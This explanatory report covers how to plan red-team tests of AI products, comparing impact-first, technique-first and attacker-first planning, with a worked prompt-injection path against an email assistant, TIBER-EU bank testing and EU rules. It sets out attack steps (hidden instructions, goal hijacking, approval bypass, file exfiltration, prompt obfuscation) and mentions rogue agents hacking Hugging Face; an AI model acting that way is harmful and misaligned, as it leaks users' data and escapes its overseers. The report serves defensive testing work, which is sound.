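In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The targets included Meta's Llama and a tool that generates video avatars. Kennedy and colleagues explain that the teams worked from six categories in a published list of AI risks, partly to judge how useful the list was. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that participants found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, and that some of the categories were too vague to be much help.

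The full report, which would have been valuable evidence about planning from a list of harms, was never published. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. One participant confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication (2025)*, that the group wrote up the vulnerabilities and exploits it found and that nobody published them.

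Companies have their own reasons to publish selectively. A firm can safely describe a flaw it has already fixed, as Microsoft did with the video component, but publishing an unfixed one would help attackers. Published cases will therefore tend to overrepresent flaws that are easy to fix. Dreadnode had a product to promote, and a slow test with few findings would have been a poor advertisement. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the 13-model contest, has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Their involvement gives the researchers better access, but it also gives companies that sell such models a part in describing the results.

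Selective publication can make impact-first and technique-first planning appear to differ when they perform equally well. For example, a company might run 40 engagements from each starting point and make ten serious findings with each. If it publishes only five findings, four might come from impact-first engagements, because a story about a scammer's chatbot is more interesting than one about a misconfigured server. Readers would then see four times as many serious findings from impact-first planning.

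None of these reports describes what a different plan would have found on the same system, so even a company that published everything would leave the main question unanswered. With little extra work, companies could make their reports more informative by publishing the number of findings from each engagement, even when it is zero, and stating whether the test behind each finding came from a feared harm, a catalogue entry or an idea someone had partway through. The Japanese institute's planning sheets already come close to this.

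## Combining consequences, attackers and catalogues in one plan

A team that records whether each test came from a feared harm, a catalogue entry or an idea partway through can also decide beforehand how much of each it wants. The Japanese chatbot team mixed its sources without setting out to. A planner can do it deliberately:

1. Rank the feared impacts, including accidents.
2. For each of the worst, work out who could cause it and trace the path back to the point where their input enters the system.
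3. Label each step on the path with a catalogue technique, where one fits.
4. Go through the techniques left over and ask whether any could be a step.
5. Test the paths, but keep part of the time for unplanned exploration.
6. Report each finding with both its technique and its impact.

This proposed procedure combines methods that different teams already use, and no experiment has compared it to a plan with a single starting point.

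### Working through the email assistant

For the first step, Majumdar and colleagues suggest asking everyone involved in a project what they cannot allow the system to do, as well as what they want from it. Suppose the answers for the email assistant are that an outsider must never read a client's correspondence and that the company must never miss a legal deadline. One path to the first impact looks like this:

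| Step on the path | Label |
|---|---|
| A message with a hidden instruction reaches the inbox | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (ATLAS) |
| The assistant drops the user's task and looks for a client's file | Goal hijacking (Microsoft) |
| The user approves the outgoing message without reading it | Human-in-the-loop bypass (Microsoft) |
| The assistant sends the file out | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (ATLAS) |

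One path to the missed deadline has a single step, in which the assistant leaves a polite complaint out of a summary. No ATLAS technique fits this step, but the planner should keep it and write a test for it, since nobody else is likely to have written one.

The planner then checks the leftover techniques:

| Technique left over | Could it be a step? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Extract LLM System Prompt | Yes, it could reveal the names of the assistant's tools | Add it to the start of the path |
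| LLM Prompt Obfuscation | Yes, it could get the hidden instruction past a filter | Test it as a variant |
| Denial of AI Service | Not in a leak, but an outage could cause a missed deadline | Add a second path to that impact |
| LLM Jailbreak | None found, since only the user sees the answer | Leave it out and record why |
| Poison Training Data | Possibly, but a supplier trained the model | Mark it "not tested" and question the supplier |

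This check would have caught the leak of an agent's design, which came early in many of the worst attacks by Microsoft's testers.

There is little evidence about how much time to reserve for exploration. In the Japanese engagement, about a quarter of the procedures were new ideas, and they worked about as often as the planned ones. A fifth to a quarter of the testing time seems a reasonable first guess. With ten days for testing, the team could spend half a day first finding out what the assistant can do, and another day and a half following up surprises.

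In the report, a finding might read: "Indirect prompt injection by email worked in 2 of 75 attempts, and one of the two sent a dummy client file to an outside address." A manager can sort such findings by impact to decide what to fix first, while an engineer can sort them by technique to see whether one fix would deal with several.

### Starting from the attacker

A third way to plan is to start from the attacker. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt this practice from network security. They reason that a team that knows an attacker's goals, resources and usual methods can test the weak points this attacker would probably use. They advise teams to write an explicit threat model, keep to it, and profile each attacker from the system's own logs and from threat intelligence (information about what real attackers do).

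Sinha and colleagues draw on a literature review in which none of the 99 papers on AI red teaming reported any work before the engagement, and none of the 69 on network red teaming reported an attack on an AI component. But published papers may be a poor guide to what companies do. Sinha and colleagues are also arguing for a position that they did not test by experiment.

Their case is strongest on likelihood. Impact-first planners guess how feasible an attack is, and a catalogue entry at most shows that someone has carried it out somewhere. In the earlier formula for expected loss, tests measure p, the chance that an attempt works, and the list of impacts supplies L, the loss. The number of attempts, n, depends on the attacker, and so does whether anyone attacks at all. If a is the chance that a particular attacker targets the system this year, then

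expected yearly loss = a × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] × (1 − s) × L

where s is again the chance of stopping a successful attack in time. Here are two invented attackers, with p at 1% and s at 50%:

| | Invoice fraudster | Investigator working for a client's rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack this year (a) | 90% | 5% |
| Attempts (n) | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that at least one works | 18% | 87% |
| Loss if nobody stops it (L) | $50,000 | $500,000 |
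| Expected yearly loss | about $4,100 | about $10,800 |

The investigator is much less likely to attack but deserves more of the team's time. This order reverses only if the chance that the investigator attacks is below about 2%, so the planner needs to judge only whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

Intelligence can help with such judgements. The four OpenClaw cases that MITRE analysed were carried out by researchers, but Microsoft mentions 336 malicious plug-ins in OpenClaw's marketplace, including password stealers disguised as trading bots. These plug-ins are much better evidence that criminals use this route, and a company whose agent installs plug-ins should plan for such attacks.

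Profiles drawn from past attacks can miss new kinds of attacker, and they don't help with accidents. Sinha and colleagues accept speculative threat models as a way to discover new attacks, provided they are grounded in reality. They also note that an AI system with aims of its own would itself be the adversary, much like a disloyal employee. In 2025 they thought such systems posed very little risk, but that judgement now looks too optimistic. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that, after rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the EU's technology chief warned that such incidents were likely to recur. A team testing a capable agent should now write a profile for the agent too.

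### How TIBER-EU tests banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a framework that combines feared consequences with the habits of real attackers. It covers a bank's people, procedures and technology, whether or not they involve AI. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a test has five main stages:

1. The bank lists its critical functions, usually ten at most. These are the ones whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its compliance with the law.
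2. It identifies the systems behind each function and sets at least one "flag" per system. A flag is a goal for the red team, such as altering payment records.
3. An outside intelligence firm spends four to six weeks studying the bank's exposed weak points and the groups likely to attack it, then proposes scenarios.
4. The bank selects at least three scenarios. Between them, they must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the secrecy of information.
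5. The red team spends two or three weeks on a detailed plan and at least twelve weeks attacking the live systems. The bank's defenders don't know about the test.

The plan starts from impacts, but the bank can change the flags after reading the intelligence report. The framework also allows one of the three scenarios to depart from what known attackers do, for example by using methods that nobody has yet seen but that experts expect.

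If the red team gets stuck, the bank can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, and record that it did so. The team can then find out what an intruder could do inside, even if it ran out of time to break in. Similarly, a team testing the email assistant could turn off the spam filter after a week of failed attempts, as long as it discloses this help in the report.

TIBER-EU ranks threats by severity and doesn't require a probability for each attack. This ranking gives planners an informed order of priority, which is often all they need to know about likelihood. The test can still understate what real attackers could do because, as the ECB acknowledges, they may have months to prepare and no legal limits.

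The framework makes it harder for sponsors to choose only the harms they are comfortable testing, because a public authority checks the scope and the bank has to explain why it left out any critical function. But a function counts as critical because of what its failure would do to the bank, so harm that falls only on customers could still go untested. The framework describes a method and reports no results, so it is not evidence that banks find more serious weaknesses this way.

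### Does Microsoft's advice conflict?

In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues told red teams to start from impacts. In June 2026, Microsoft told them to treat its seven new categories of agent failure as mandatory, and singled out four as essential for any agent that handles live data or is exposed to the outside: goal hijacking, visual attacks, session context contamination and capability disclosure. But it told agent builders that the list is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and that they should ask, for each failure that could occur in their system, whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it.

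These recommendations are mostly compatible. A red team can start from impacts, spend most of its time on them, and still give every applicable category a minimum test. They conflict when a category leads to none of the feared harms, because an impact-first planner would drop it and a planner following the 2026 advice would keep it.

For the email assistant, the conflict is small. Two of the seven categories don't apply because the assistant doesn't operate a screen or work with other agents. Testing the other five at half a day each would take two and a half days. But the plan already covers goal hijacking as a step in stealing mail, and the team can test capability disclosure in minutes by asking the assistant about its tools. The remaining three would take a day and a half. That seems worthwhile, since the categories come from a year of real engagements and a planner's list of harms may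 be incomplete.

Treating the seven as a complete checklist would be a worse mistake. They don't include bypassing human approval, the failure that Microsoft's testers exploited most consistently, because the 2025 list already covered it.

### When each starting point deserves more weight

If a product has a known use, the plan should start from impacts. Scale similarly recommends testing against safety requirements written for the specific product. Attacker profiles should also get a large share of the plan when the product handles money or secrets and there are good records of who steals them.

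Before releasing a general-purpose model, the developer should start with a broad catalogue and open-ended testing. For the few disasters that don't depend on the application, the developer should still start from impacts.

After a fix, the team should begin with techniques and rerun the test that exposed the flaw. An attack that worked in 2 of 75 attempts would fail 75 times in a row about 13% of the time even if the fix had done nothing. The team needs 111 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%, or 14 if the attack used to work 20% of the time.

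After a fix passes the old test, the team should try other wordings of the attack and other routes to the same impact. When nobody can fully repair an AI weakness, Sinha and colleagues recommend treating it as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability within that class. Blocking one wording of an injection closes one vulnerability but leaves the class open. Majumdar and colleagues add that someone must check whether the fix has caused new problems. For example, a stricter filter on the email assistant might stop the injection but also hide real complaints.

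A buyer comparing vendors needs every product tested with the same techniques, number of attempts and judge. Even then, a weak agent may look safe because it can't carry out the attacker's task either, as Zhu and Yang (2026) warn in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, which tested agents in simulated office work. If one agent finishes 90% of its ordinary tasks and attackers hijack it 10% of the time, while another finishes 40% and they hijack it 6% of the time, the second isn't clearly safer. Buyers should look at usefulness and risk together.

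They should also put the same effort into adapting attacks to each vendor's product. In one set of tasks, Zhu and Yang's method, which learns from how far each attempt gets, had a 77.1% success rate, compared with 58.3% for the best existing automatic method. If only one vendor's product faced the stronger method, that product would look worse for that reason alone. The impacts the buyer fears should still determine which techniques go into the comparison.

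A legal duty can settle the starting point. The EU's most significant banks must undergo tests based on threat intelligence at least every three years, and the ECB has adopted TIBER-EU for these tests, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets binding requirements for the scope and method of the tests and for the repairs afterwards. Other companies have longer to prepare because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

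### What the EU code asks of model developers

The EU already has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties it covers, a group that would not include the maker of the email assistant.

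Companies that sign the code commit to a process that starts from impacts. They must consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, they write scenarios in which it could happen, model the pathways that lead to it, and estimate its probability and severity.

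The code addresses attackers at the testing stage. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it in the scenario, and they must give the model the tools it would have in expected use. They must also do open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The code lists red teaming as one possible method and doesn't require any catalogue of attack techniques. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as the ten-day engagements compared earlier.

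The code lets companies decide how many scenarios to write and in how much detail, as long as both are "appropriate". For the four named risks, companies must also use the model's capabilities to define the levels for judging whether a risk is acceptable, but they can choose whether to include estimates of the risk itself. A company could therefore estimate the likelihood of harm carefully but give that estimate little weight in the final decision.

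Signing the code is voluntary, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies may comply with the binding law behind it in some other way. Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Mätzler reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August.

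By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessments. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check those claims. Without such checks, an outsider can't tell whether a company chose its scenarios well.

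### Cost and responsibility

Labelling steps and checking leftover techniques add work to a mixed plan, but they take little time. If labelling takes ten minutes for each of 12 steps, and checking takes five minutes for each of 40 leftover techniques, the two jobs take five hours and 20 minutes. In a ten-day engagement, that is less than a day of lost testing.

Threat intelligence can cost much more. The ECB doesn't expect banks to repeat a full test more often than about every three years, because of the money and staff required. A small company can't pay an outside firm for six weeks of research, but it can spend half a day reviewing its own logs and published reports of attacks against similar products. If it finds nothing useful, it should mark its attacker profiles as guesses and spend the remaining time testing.

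The other objection is that shared planning blurs responsibility. If the test misses a serious failure, the manager can blame the attacker profiles, the intelligence firm can blame the testers, and the testers can blame the list of impacts. TIBER-EU limits this by separating the roles. The intelligence firm describes the threats, the red team attacks, and a small group inside the bank manages the test and its risks. The bank alone is responsible for choosing suitable firms.

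The EU code also requires companies to divide up responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company behind the email assistant could use a simpler division:

| Decision | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| Which impacts matter most | The product manager, after consulting clients |
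| Which attackers are likely | The head of security |
| Which techniques to test and what to explore | The leader of the red team |
| Which remaining risks to accept | A senior executive |
| Who tells the model's supplier about a flaw | Whoever the rules of engagement name |

The last row is easy to forget. Sinha and colleagues describe a flaw that let people extract a model's training data. OpenAI patched it after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

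In a small company, one person may have to make several of these decisions. Even then, the product manager should not also accept the remaining risks, because a manager with a launch date has a reason to understate them.
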